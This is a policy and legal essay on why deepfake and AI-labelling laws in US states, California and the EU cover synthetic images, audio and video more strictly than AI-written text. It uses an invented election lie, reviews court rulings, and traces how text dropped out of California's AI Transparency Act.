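# Why AI rules treat synthetic text differently from synthetic images and voice

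## One false statement in four forms, and the terms the rules use

Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has generated or substantially altered. Legislatures, online platforms and AI companies have written many rules for it, most of them aimed at deception. Many of these rules cover images, audio and video but not text. Others include text but regulate it less strictly, although language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluently on almost any subject.

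In this invented example, a county votes in three days, and someone working against one of the candidates has used AI tools to spread a false claim about her in four forms. The claim is that she told a dinner for her donors that she would close the county hospital. The first form is a written post: "I was at the donor dinner on Tuesday. She told us, 'The hospital closes in my first year.' Nobody in the room objected. Ask her about it before you vote." The second is a screenshot of a phone showing a message from her to a donor, with the sentence the post attributes to her. The third is a twelve-second audio clip in which a clone of her voice says the sentence over restaurant noise. The fourth is a video of her saying it at the table.

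A voter who believes the lie takes the same belief to the polling station whichever form it came in. Yet many rules cover only the audio clip and the video, or those two and the screenshot. By January 2026, 28 US states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. That overview counts only videos, images and audio as deepfakes. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to companies whose systems write text, but its duties cover only images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The European Union's rules do cover written text, but they exempt text under human review and do not extend that exemption to fake recordings.

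### Modality, and the awkward case of the screenshot

Modality is the form that content takes. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, names four: text, image, audio and video. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a non-binding commentary on part of that law, define each one. Text is a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read for its meaning. An image is a static arrangement of visual information that people can see. Audio is an audible signal that varies over time, and video is a sequence of images over time, with or without sound.

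The screenshot is a still picture, so it falls under "image", though everything it conveys is text. It also purports to be a record of a message, whereas the written post is only somebody's claim that she made the remark.

How the forger made the screenshot matters too. An image generator could have drawn the whole phone screen. A language model could have written the message, which the forger then typed into a fake-chat template and captured. Or the forger could have made up the message without AI and used the same template. The three screenshots might look identical on a voter's phone, but a rule about AI-generated images would cover only the one the image generator drew.

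It is less clear whether the screenshot is a deepfake. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio or video that falsely appears to be an authentic record of a person, place or event. The AI Act's definition also covers objects and "entities", which the European Commission reads as animals and other living things. The maker's intention is irrelevant under that definition, so a clip that began as a joke can qualify if the foreseeable audience would take it for real. The subject does not have to exist either, because the Commission reads "existing" to include whatever could plausibly exist. The video of the dinner easily qualifies. The screenshot qualifies only if a message on a phone is an object or an event, and the Commission's explanations of those words (material items, realistic scenes) leave that open. The written post is not a deepfake, however well it imitates the candidate's writing style,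 because the definition does not cover text.

"Substantially altered" also needs a boundary, since cameras and word processors now routinely use AI. The Commission counts spell-checking, translation and removing background noise as standard editing. Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change goes beyond standard editing, and so does swapping a face. If a guest really had recorded the dinner, removing the clatter of plates would leave it an ordinary recording. Changing "stays open" to "closes" in a clone of her voice would make it synthetic even though a human spoke the rest, because content that mixes human and AI work still counts as synthetic.

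### Labels, marks and guesses

A visible label is a notice, seen or heard, that content is AI-generated, such as a caption under a video or a spoken sentence before an audio clip. A machine-readable mark is a signal, in the content or attached to it, that software can read. In its 2024 act, the California Legislature called these "manifest" and "latent" disclosures, and defined latent as present but not manifest. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, a bill reworking the act, became law on 30 September 2026. The June draft of that bill had dropped both words from the definitions.

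A machine-readable mark can be attached to a file or embedded in its content. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and OpenAI. Engineers use "watermark" to mean a mark embedded in the content. In a picture or sound file it may consist of changes too small to notice, and in text it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words.

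Lawmakers use "watermarking" more loosely. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, analysed 43 American and European bills and laws and six other official documents. They found that "watermarking" could mean hidden signals, visible stamps, metadata, or any means of tracing where content came from, while "provenance" had much the same meaning throughout. A bill that demands a "watermark" may therefore leave a company unsure whether a caption is enough.

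If a voter copies the written post into a neighbourhood chat, its metadata is lost, because metadata is attached to the file and only the words are copied. A watermark could in principle survive, since it lies in the words, but it needs enough of them to form a pattern. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Union's voluntary code of practice asks for watermarks in free-form text, meaning ordinary running text like this post, only when it is longer than 200 tokens. A token is the unit a language model writes in, a word or a piece of one, and 200 tokens make roughly 150 English words. The post about the hospital has about 30 words, so it falls below the threshold.

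If a text carries no mark, an AI-text classifier can only estimate from its style whether an AI system wrote it. For a person under suspicion, the most important measure is the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked or human-made items that a detector wrongly flags. If a platform runs 10,000 human-written posts about the election through a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the classifier will wrongly flag about 100 of them. Watermark detectors also have a false-positive rate, since unmarked text can show the watermark's pattern by chance.

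### Four duties, and who bears them

Several parties are involved in making and spreading the cloned-voice clip. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system, here a voice-cloning service. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system, for example to publish its output, and here is, say, a consultancy working for a rival campaign. The platform is the social network on which the clip spreads.

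The AI Act does not count everyone involved in using AI as a "deployer". Employees who make the clip on the consultancy's instructions are not separate deployers. A campaign that merely commissioned an advertisement, with no control over whether or how the agency used AI, is not a deployer either, nor is a private person acting in a purely personal capacity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media for no professional purpose, and places that use outside the Act. A neighbour using a voice-cloning app for personal reasons would therefore not have to label the output under the Act, though the company behind the app would still have to mark it.

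Public debate often runs together four duties that these parties may owe.

| Duty | Who usually bears it | What it would mean for the cloned-voice clip |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive content | Whoever distributes the content; sometimes the platform | The consultancy may not circulate the clip |
| Visible label | Deployer | The consultancy must add a notice that listeners can hear or see |
| Machine-readable mark | Provider | The voice-cloning company must build in a signal that software can read |
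| Notice that one is talking to a machine | Provider | Nothing, unless the cloned voice telephones voters and answers their questions |

A ban depends on whether content deceives, and may apply even if its maker openly admits to using AI. California's AB 2839 forbade people and committees to distribute certain deceptive election material knowingly and with malice, while its AB 2655 required large platforms to block such material. A federal judge has since stopped the state from enforcing AB 2839 at all and from enforcing AB 2655 against the platforms X and Rumble. Bans and labeling duties do overlap. Most of the state laws on political deepfakes that Ballotpedia counted exempt material with a disclosure statement, so in practice these bans work as a duty to label. In Europe, however, a label does not change whether content is lawful, and a defamatory or fraudulent clip stays unlawful with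 a caption on it.

The other three duties concern origin, so they would apply equally to a true statement. People must be able to perceive a visible label unaided. The European Commission therefore does not let a deployer rely on the hidden mark that the provider has already embedded, since a voter listening to the clip would need special software to find it. California's 2024 act instead required the provider to offer users the option of a visible label and let the users decide whether to include it.

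Providers must apply the machine-readable marks because only they control the system when it produces the content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of the amending bill, lists what the 2024 act required this kind of mark, a "latent disclosure", to contain where feasible: the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Because a mark is useless without a way to read it, European law also requires providers to make a means of detection available.

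In the European Union, a provider must design a chatbot or voice assistant so that people learn, at the latest when the exchange begins, that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This rule treats typed and spoken exchanges alike. But the notice applies to the conversation and doesn't accompany text copied from it. If a voter asked a campaign's chatbot about the hospital, received the false quotation and pasted it into an email to her sister, the sister would see an unmarked sentence.

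The European scheme mostly does not cover platforms. A service that only hosts or transmits what others made is not a deployer, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve the marks and labels it receives. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on online services, goes further for the largest platforms. Its list of measures for reducing risk includes prominently marking fake images, audio and video, whatever tool produced them. In 2025, California gave large platforms their own duties, including reading provenance data that follows widely adopted standards.

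Legislators have more often placed the duty to disclose on the person who publishes than on the AI tool's provider. Of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues studied, 26 required users of AI tools to disclose that use and 14 required providers to build disclosures in. Only one did both. Seven prohibited removing a disclosure. Only seven of the 43 had become law, and the search ended in January 2025, so the counts mostly reflect proposals rather than current law.

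### Four positions on leaving text out

Four positions recur in the debate over whether rules should treat the written post like the video. One is that people trust recordings as evidence of what happened, so a fake recording needs stricter rules than a false written report. A technical objection is that nobody can mark AI-generated text, or detect it afterwards, reliably enough for a rule to depend on it. Many defenders of free expression hold that writing is ordinary speech, and that governments should not make people declare how they composed it. The fourth position, opposed to the other three, is that false text does as much harm as a false recording and the rules should cover it too.

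## Laws against deceptive fakes in elections, robocalls and sexual images

Texas passed the first American law against political deepfakes in 2019. It covers only video, so a cloned voice on its own falls outside it. The law defines a deepfake as "a video, created with the intent to deceive", that seems to show a real person doing something that never happened. It is a crime to create one to harm a candidate or sway the result and have it published within 30 days of an election.

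### Which forms the election statutes cover

*Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compares the Texas statute with those of 17 other states. Most of the 17 list images, audio and video. Delaware's definition, for example, covers "an image, an audio recording, or a video recording" of a person's appearance, speech or conduct, and Washington's has the same list. Wisconsin and Idaho list audio and video but not still pictures, so neither state's statute covers a doctored photograph of a candidate.

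Some legislatures were stricter about the form of a fake than about the tool used to make it. The Texas and Minnesota definitions do not mention AI or any other specific technology. Minnesota requires only that the fake depend substantially on "technical means" rather than on a human impressionist's skill. An editor using ordinary software without AI could therefore break the Minnesota law, but someone who posted the transcript of a speech invented entirely by a language model could not.

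Three of these statutes come close to covering a fabricated written quotation. California's definition of "materially deceptive" content covers "audio or visual media", including "deepfakes and the output of chatbots". Chatbots mostly produce text, but the definition covers their output only if it is audio or visual media that would pass for an authentic record of what it depicts. A faked screenshot of a message might meet that test, but the written post about the donor dinner would not.

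Florida's 2024 statute on AI in political advertising probably does not cover text. It requires a disclaimer on ads that contain AI-generated images, video, audio, graphics "or other digital content". That last phrase could include prose if read alone, but the drafters named text in their definition of what generative AI can produce and left it off the list of covered content. The content must also appear to depict a real person performing an action that did not occur, and a sentence quoting a candidate reports an action without depicting it. A court could interpret "depict" broadly enough to include such a sentence, but a prosecutor would be taking a risk by relying on that.

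New York's law is the most likely exception. Larkin found that it does not define the form of the media it regulates, so on that reading it does not automatically exclude written quotations.

The number of states with election deepfake laws has grown since January 2026, when Ballotpedia counted 28. In August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reported figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures: 29 states had such laws in effect, and courts had permanently blocked those of two more, California and Hawaii. The total matches the 31 states with enacted laws in MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Alaska's legislators removed the election deepfake provision from their bill, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

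Most of the 31 states allow a deepfake that carries a disclaimer. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as forbidding deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer, though Axios leaves Oregon off its list. The disclaimer rules are written for recordings and pictures. New Hampshire requires a spoken notice at the beginning and end of a fake audio clip, and every two minutes in between if the clip is longer than two minutes. California required the notice on visual media to be at least as large as the largest other text in the picture.

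Maryland's new act, which the governor approved in May 2026, treats written falsehoods and deepfakes differently. According to the summary in LegiScan's *MD SB141* (2026), the state's elections administrator must or may act on credible reports of "election misinformation or election disinformation, including a deepfake", and must publish the correct information. These provisions are broad enough to cover a false written post. But the act's ban on knowingly or recklessly making or spreading materially false information applies only to deepfakes, so officials cannot use it to prosecute someone for a written post.

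Prosecutions under these laws are rare. Larkin found no apparent case arising from manipulated media in the 2024 elections and called the statutes "largely symbolic".

### What the courts have decided

The statutes have fared worse in court than with voters. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video, and in September he signed AB 2839, which bans distributing deceptive election material, and AB 2655, which requires large platforms to block it. Kohls sued the same day. X, Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later sued too.

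Within weeks, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court for eastern California issued a preliminary injunction blocking enforcement of AB 2839 while the case continued, except for a part concerning audio content. In August 2025 he struck down the whole law, finding that no part could remain in force without the rest.

*Kohls v. Bonta*, by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, sets out the grounds for the ruling. Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, so it faced strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. He accepted that California had a serious interest in honest elections, but found that it had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies from opponents. The law also let people sue over videos that had not injured them. It was too vague, and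 the state's own lawyers could not tell the judge whether the Harris video broke it. California argued that satirists needed only to add a disclaimer, but Mendez answered that a compulsory notice would "kill the joke". That objection to compelled speech is also relevant to proposals to label writing.

AB 2655 failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute that shields online services from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655 for X and Rumble, so he did not rule on their free-speech claims.

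In September 2025, California appealed both results to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers answered in March. They now argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, because it singles out political content and interferes with platforms' moderation choices. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) and a brief from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) support them. Axios reports that California and Hawaii have meanwhile turned to other approaches. A Hawaii law passed in July 2026 forbids deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent.

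Mendez objected to AB 2839 mainly because it involved officials separating true political speech from false. His reasoning had little to do with sound or pictures, and it would apply at least as strongly to a ban on false written claims.

Challenges to Minnesota's deepfake law have mostly failed on procedural grounds. The law makes it a crime to knowingly spread a deepfake in order to harm a candidate or influence an election. It applies within 90 days of a party's nominating convention and during the voting period before an election. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for a preliminary injunction, which Judge Laura Provinzino refused in January 2025. She found that Kohls lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, because no reasonable viewer would think his labelled parodies were real, and that Franson had waited too long. As PYMNTS noted, she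 did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and Kohls and Franson appealed. Larkin reports that a misinformation expert who submitted an affidavit defending the law was accused of using AI to write it. The law would not have covered the affidavit, because it was text.

X sued separately. In December 2025 Provinzino held that the company had no standing to bring its Section 230 challenge before anyone had tried to enforce the law against it, FindLaw reports. She did not decide its First Amendment claim. X amended its complaint, and the state has asked her to dismiss the amended version too, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

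A dispute over printed flyers led to a court challenge to Montana's deepfake law. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had altered photographs of candidates to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, who opened an investigation and later said he would dismiss the complaints. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a federal judge held on 16 September 2026 that the law probably violates the First Amendment because, although protecting elections is a compelling interest, the law was not narrowly drawn to serve it. Her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, so everyone else in Montana must still obey the law. If the committee had made the same insinuation in a plain sentence without a photograph,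 the candidates would have had a much weaker complaint under a law on deepfakes.

### The Biden robocall, and telephone rules for voice and text

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, registered Democrats received calls in which an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. State prosecutors charged Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, with 26 crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, fined him $6 million.

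Neither the charges nor the fine depended on the use of AI. The New Hampshire charges came from laws older than the state's deepfake statute, which the robocall helped bring about. The FCC fined Kramer for breaking its caller ID rules, because his calls appeared to come from the number of a former state party chair. Congress extended the ban on fraudulent caller ID to text messages in 2018, so Kramer would have risked the same penalty if he had texted the president's supposed advice from the same number.

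The FCC's response to AI itself was narrower. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Such calls to mobile phones now require the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies. The ruling did not ban cloned voices, and the consent requirement applies whether or not the message is true, so even an accurate reminder to vote needs consent if it uses a cloned voice.

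Text messages fall under a different part of the same act. The FCC has long treated a text as a kind of call, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the words "artificial or prerecorded voice" do not apply to texts, because they have no voice. Texts are still subject to the restriction on automatic dialling equipment, but in 2021 the Supreme Court read that restriction to cover only equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. A campaign that works from a list of registered voters generally does not use such equipment. It could have a language model write a different message to each voter, with a false quotation in every one, and the rule on AI voices would not apply.

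The FCC noticed this gap. In August 2024 it proposed that callers disclose their use of AI, and its proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" included text written by a language model. The proposal shows that a telephone regulator can write one definition that covers both voice and text.

### Sexual images

In 2025 Congress passed its first law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or computer-made. Its term for computer-made images, "digital forgery", covers only an intimate *visual depiction* that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

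The limit leaves out sound and writing. The act applies if someone uses AI to make a nude picture of a classmate and posts it to a forum, but not if he posts a sexually explicit story written by a chatbot that gives her full name and school. She may have a claim for defamation or harassment over the story, but she cannot use the act's 48-hour removal procedure. Congress focused on images because of the harm it set out to address, and states have also focused on images. Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes.

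Minnesota has tried to regulate the tools themselves with a 2026 "nudification" ban targeting AI systems that produce fake nude images of identifiable people. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office opposed the company's request for an emergency order, arguing in a brief that xAI had waited until the last minute and that its main alleged injury was financial. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

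### Older laws that apply whatever the form

Defamation law covers text. In most American states a person must prove that someone published a false statement of fact about her to others, that it harmed her reputation, and that the publisher was at fault. Modern deepfake statutes treat fake speech more strictly than fake text, but the common law treated libel, which is written, as more serious than slander, which is spoken, because writing lasts and travels.

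A false quotation can be defamatory. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over remarks that a journalist had attributed to him in quotation marks and that he said he had never made. The Supreme Court reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words, so an invented quotation can damage a person in a way that a hostile paraphrase cannot. It also held that changing someone's words is not enough unless the change materially alters their meaning. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), politicians must also show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

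Fraud law is just as broad. The federal wire fraud statute covers schemes to take money or property by means of "writings, signs, signals, pictures, or sounds" sent electronically. That list includes every form of synthetic content, though it was written decades before anyone could generate any. The statute does not protect voters as such, because a vote is not money or property, but it could cover fundraising based on an invented quotation.

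Federal election law bars candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to be "speaking or writing" for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent. Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule on deepfakes, but in September 2024 the commission declined to write one, explaining that the existing ban was technology-neutral and so already applied to AI. However, the ban binds only federal candidates and the people who work for them.

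The remaining category is lying to voters about how, when or whether they may vote. In 2016 Douglass Mackey, a far-right influencer, posted images on Twitter telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Federal prosecutors charged him under a post-Civil War law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights. The charge did not depend on whether he lied in a picture or a sentence. A jury convicted him in 2023, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

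Minnesota also directly bans people from knowingly spreading false information about voting within 60 days of an election if they intend to stop someone from casting a ballot. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, blocked the state from enforcing this law against one group, the Minnesota Voters Alliance. According to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026), the court reasoned that the law reached protected political speech even where the claims were false, and that it banned false statements made "at any time" and "in any place". The court rejected Minnesota's argument that the group's speech caused a legally recognised harm by keeping people from voting.

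Minnesota's voting law, which covers lies in any form, faced First Amendment problems, but so did AB 2839, which applied to audio and visual media, and the Montana law. This weakens one possible explanation for leaving text out of the deepfake laws, that a law confined to recordings is safer in court.

### The hospital lie under three statutes and defamation law

Suppose the candidate in the hospital example lives in Texas, Minnesota or Florida. Three days before the vote, the forger publishes the claim, knowing it is false and intending to make her lose. He meets the intent and timing requirements of the Texas and Minnesota laws, so whether he broke them depends almost entirely on the form of the forgery.

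| Form of the lie | Texas | Minnesota | Florida | Defamation law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written post | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| Screenshot of a message | Not covered | Arguably covered | Arguably covered, if AI helped to make it | Covered |
| Cloned-voice clip | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if it is in an advertisement | Covered |
| Video | Covered | Covered | Covered, if it is in an advertisement | Covered |

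Fake screenshots of a candidate's messages are again the hard case. Minnesota's definition includes electronic images, and a reasonable person could believe that a picture of a phone screen shows the candidate's own words. Whether the forger used AI makes no difference in Minnesota, but Florida's law doesn't cover a picture made with a fake-chat template and no AI. Florida's law also applies only to political advertising, so it may not cover a clip that an anonymous account shares without paying to promote it. An advertiser who uses the clip can comply by adding the disclaimer.

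The candidate would have the same defamation claim against the writer of the post as against the maker of the video. She would have to prove that the words were false, that the forger knew it, and that they damaged her reputation. Damage might be hard to prove, because closing a hospital is a lawful policy that some voters may favour. Her better argument is that the quotation makes her appear to have told donors something she was hiding from everyone else.

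Defamation law is too slow to help her before the election. American courts almost never order someone to take down a statement before a trial has established that it is defamatory, and a trial may be a year or more away. Of the 18 deepfake statutes that Larkin compared, 14, including Minnesota's, allow injunctions, which a judge can in principle grant before polling day. In Minnesota the candidate could therefore ask a court to stop the clip and the video within the three days that matter. For the post, which makes the same accusation, she would have to rely on her own denial and a lawsuit after the election.

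## Laws that require AI output to be marked: California, the EU and Asia

The deepfake statutes do not clearly cover the written post about the hospital, and a defamation suit would come too late. A marking law applies earlier, when the AI system produces the content. The provider must build a signal into everything the system makes, true or false, so no official has to judge whether an item deceives anyone. This requirement need not be limited to recordings. California's legislators first applied parts of it to text but later removed text, while the European Union's lawmakers added text to a proposal that had covered only images, audio and video.

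### How text dropped out of California's SB 942

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 942, the bill that became the AI Transparency Act, in January 2024. The version of 20 March required large providers to offer a tool that recognises their output, to label the output visibly and to hide a machine-readable mark in it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that April, the tool had to cover both text and audio. Text also needed a visible label but no hidden mark, while audio needed a hidden mark but no visible label, presumably because audio has no visible form.

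| Version | Recognition tool | Visible label | Hidden mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, images, video | Images, video, audio |
| June 2024 | Images, video, audio, "other digital content" | Same list, but only if the user wants it | Images, video, audio, "other digital content" |
| 19 August 2024, and as enacted | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, if the user wants it | Images, video, audio |
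| After SB 1000, September 2026 | Images, video, audio | None | Images, video, audio |

The largest change came in June, when the bill reached the Assembly. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), staff explained that embedding disclosures in text was "not yet feasible at scale" and that the amended bill therefore left text off its list. They also noted that the new list ended with "other digital content", which a court could take to include text, and suggested clarifying this in the bill.

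The phrase probably came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The senators' staff had recommended the order's definition of generative AI to Becker. The order listed text and "other digital content" as separate items, which would have made the bill's omission of text look deliberate. The legislature still removed the doubt in the 19 August version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), which replaced the phrase with "content that is any combination thereof". Governor Newsom signed the bill a month later.

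The record also contains a reason besides feasibility. The senators' analysis opens with the observation that audio recordings, video recordings and still images can be "powerful evidence of the truth", and that fakes of them used to be fairly easy to detect. The Senate Judiciary Committee repeated this observation in July 2025, when it considered the first set of amendments. By that reasoning, text would be a marginal case even if it were easy to mark.

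An earlier California statute, which ordered a state study of deepfakes, defines a deepfake as audio or visual content. But it also defines a wider category, "digital content forgery", as the use of technology to fabricate or manipulate audio, visual or text content with intent to mislead. The legislature used this wider definition only to describe what officials should investigate.

Another 2024 bill, AB 3211 by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required large platforms to find and label "inauthentic text content" using the best available methods, including analysis of user behavior. It would not have required the text itself to be marked. The bill did not become law.

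### The industry claim that no program could watermark text

A coalition of trade associations led by TechNet opposed SB 942 throughout the spring. In a passage that the senators' staff quoted in April, the coalition told legislators that "there isn't a program that can watermark text", called compliance impossible and asked them to remove references to text watermarking.

For text, the bill required a visible notice and metadata giving the tool, date and time, but not a hidden watermark. The notice had to be permanent or difficult to remove, as far as was technically feasible. If the coalition meant the notice, its claim was wrong, since any chatbot can add a sentence to its answer, though it would have been right to object that users can easily delete that sentence. Fábrega and colleagues found across many bills that "watermark" could mean either a caption or a hidden signal, so legislators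 could easily have taken an objection to one as an objection to the other.

If the coalition meant a hidden signal, its claim was out of date by 14 May 2024, when Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced a text watermark for the Gemini app and website. The method slightly changes the model's odds of picking each token, leaving a pattern that software can look for. Researchers at the University of Maryland had released code for a similar method in 2023. The coalition's letters cite researchers at the same university, who had broken existing watermarks, as evidence against the bill.

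TechNet's *FLOOR ALERT SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) nevertheless repeats the claim. It opposes the bill as amended on 16 May, so the coalition must have sent it at least two days after Google's announcement. By 11 June the wording had softened. TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), a letter to two committee chairs, describes text watermarking as "still in its infancy" and compliance as "nearly impossible". The letter does not explain the change or mention Google, although Google belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of its four signatories.

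The June version of the claim was easier to defend, because Google reported that its watermark worked best on long, varied answers, worked less well on short factual ones, and could lose much of its signal when someone thoroughly rewrote or translated the text. "Not yet feasible at scale" was harder to defend, because Google had just put the watermark into a consumer product, though few other companies had followed.

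The Assembly committee's staff pointed to standards as the difference between text and images. They wrote that engineers had made progress on common standards for marking images and video, but that how to watermark text was "far less clear". The weakness of text watermarks cannot alone explain the different treatment, because the staff also described weaknesses in image watermarks. A screenshot or ordinary editing software could strip a watermark from a picture, they wrote, and a forger could add one to a genuine photograph by passing it through an AI system unaltered. Images stayed in the bill anyway. The act requires a mark to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove only "to the extent it is technically feasible", which would have allowed for an imperfect text watermark too.

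That reason applies only to the hidden mark. Offering users a line that reads "written with AI" needs no standard, and by June the visible label was optional for users. It was still dropped for text, and the committee's analysis gives no separate reason.

The recognition tool is an intermediate case. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected to it because AI-text classifiers had judged parts of the US Constitution to be machine-written. The staff answered that providers only had to recognise their own output, and that an online service could do so by keeping a record of everything it produced, perhaps as cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from each item. Such a record could have worked for text without a watermark, but changing one word would change the whole hash. A provider could store full passages to allow looser matching, but it would then be keeping its users'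 private writing.

### The California amendments of 2025 and 2026

California's legislature has revisited the act in two successive years without extending it to text. AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency rules were due to apply. It also added duties for large platforms from January 2027 and for makers of cameras and voice recorders from January 2028.

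Only the platform duties might cover text, because the California Legislature wrote them for "content", without the usual list of images, video and audio. A platform must detect provenance data in or attached to the content it distributes, show users what the data reveals and avoid knowingly stripping it out. But these duties cover only data that follows widely adopted specifications from a standards body. A typed or pasted post ordinarily carries no such data, and a platform need not look for one company's text watermark unless that watermark meets such a specification.

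AB 2713, which became law on 30 September 2026, makes it slightly easier for the platform duties to cover text. It extends them to data "otherwise associated with" content, according to the version published by CalMatters (2026), so the data need not be attached to the content itself. If a standards body approved a way to match a paragraph against a provider's records, platforms might have to use it. The law also confirms that platforms have no duties for data outside the adopted standards.

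SB 1000, which became law on the same day and took effect at once, abolished the threshold of one million monthly users, so small providers now fall under the act. It also abolished the optional visible label. Becker argued that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. The hidden mark remains compulsory for images, video and audio, and must now also record whether the system created the item or altered it. Providers can ignore "minor modifications", which the law lists, such as cropping, noise removal and changes to brightness, sharpness or file size. The list covers only edits to pictures, recordings and files. It did not need to include text edits such as spell-checking, because the mark is not required for text.

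The definition of a generative AI system still includes systems that produce text. Read literally, the version that CalMatters (2026) reproduces therefore requires a small company whose only product is a text chatbot to offer the public a free tool for checking whether its system made an image.

Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in their 16 June 2026 analysis of SB 1000, repeated their statement from two years earlier that it was "far less clear" how text should be watermarked. Six days before, the European Commission had published a code of practice specifying when providers should watermark text and when they need not. Nobody registered opposition to SB 1000, and TechNet offered to support it if the committee made further changes, none of which concerned text.

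A press release from Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), quotes the three professors who chaired the European working group on marking. They call the EU's rules "aligned with CAITA's provisions", meaning those of the California act. That is a fair description of the rules for pictures and recordings, but California has no provisions for text.

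### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required disclosure of deepfakes in image, audio or video and did not mention text. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to put text in the same sentence as audio and visual content. The final Act of 2024 covers text, but how strictly depends on who has the duty.

Article 50(2) applies the same rule to synthetic audio, images, video and text. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format so that it is detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable (different companies' tools can work together), robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, providers may consider the limitations of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. An explanatory passage at the front of the Act lists methods they might combine,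 including watermarks, metadata, logs of output and fingerprints. California responded to immature technology by removing text from its law, while the EU kept text in and allowed providers to meet a lower standard.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which applies to deployers, is stricter on deepfakes than on text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, whatever its subject. Someone who publishes AI-written text must disclose it only if the purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even that text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a broadcaster must label a synthetic video even if its editors have checked it. If the video is evidently satire or fiction, the broadcaster must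 still label it but may place the notice where it does not spoil the work.

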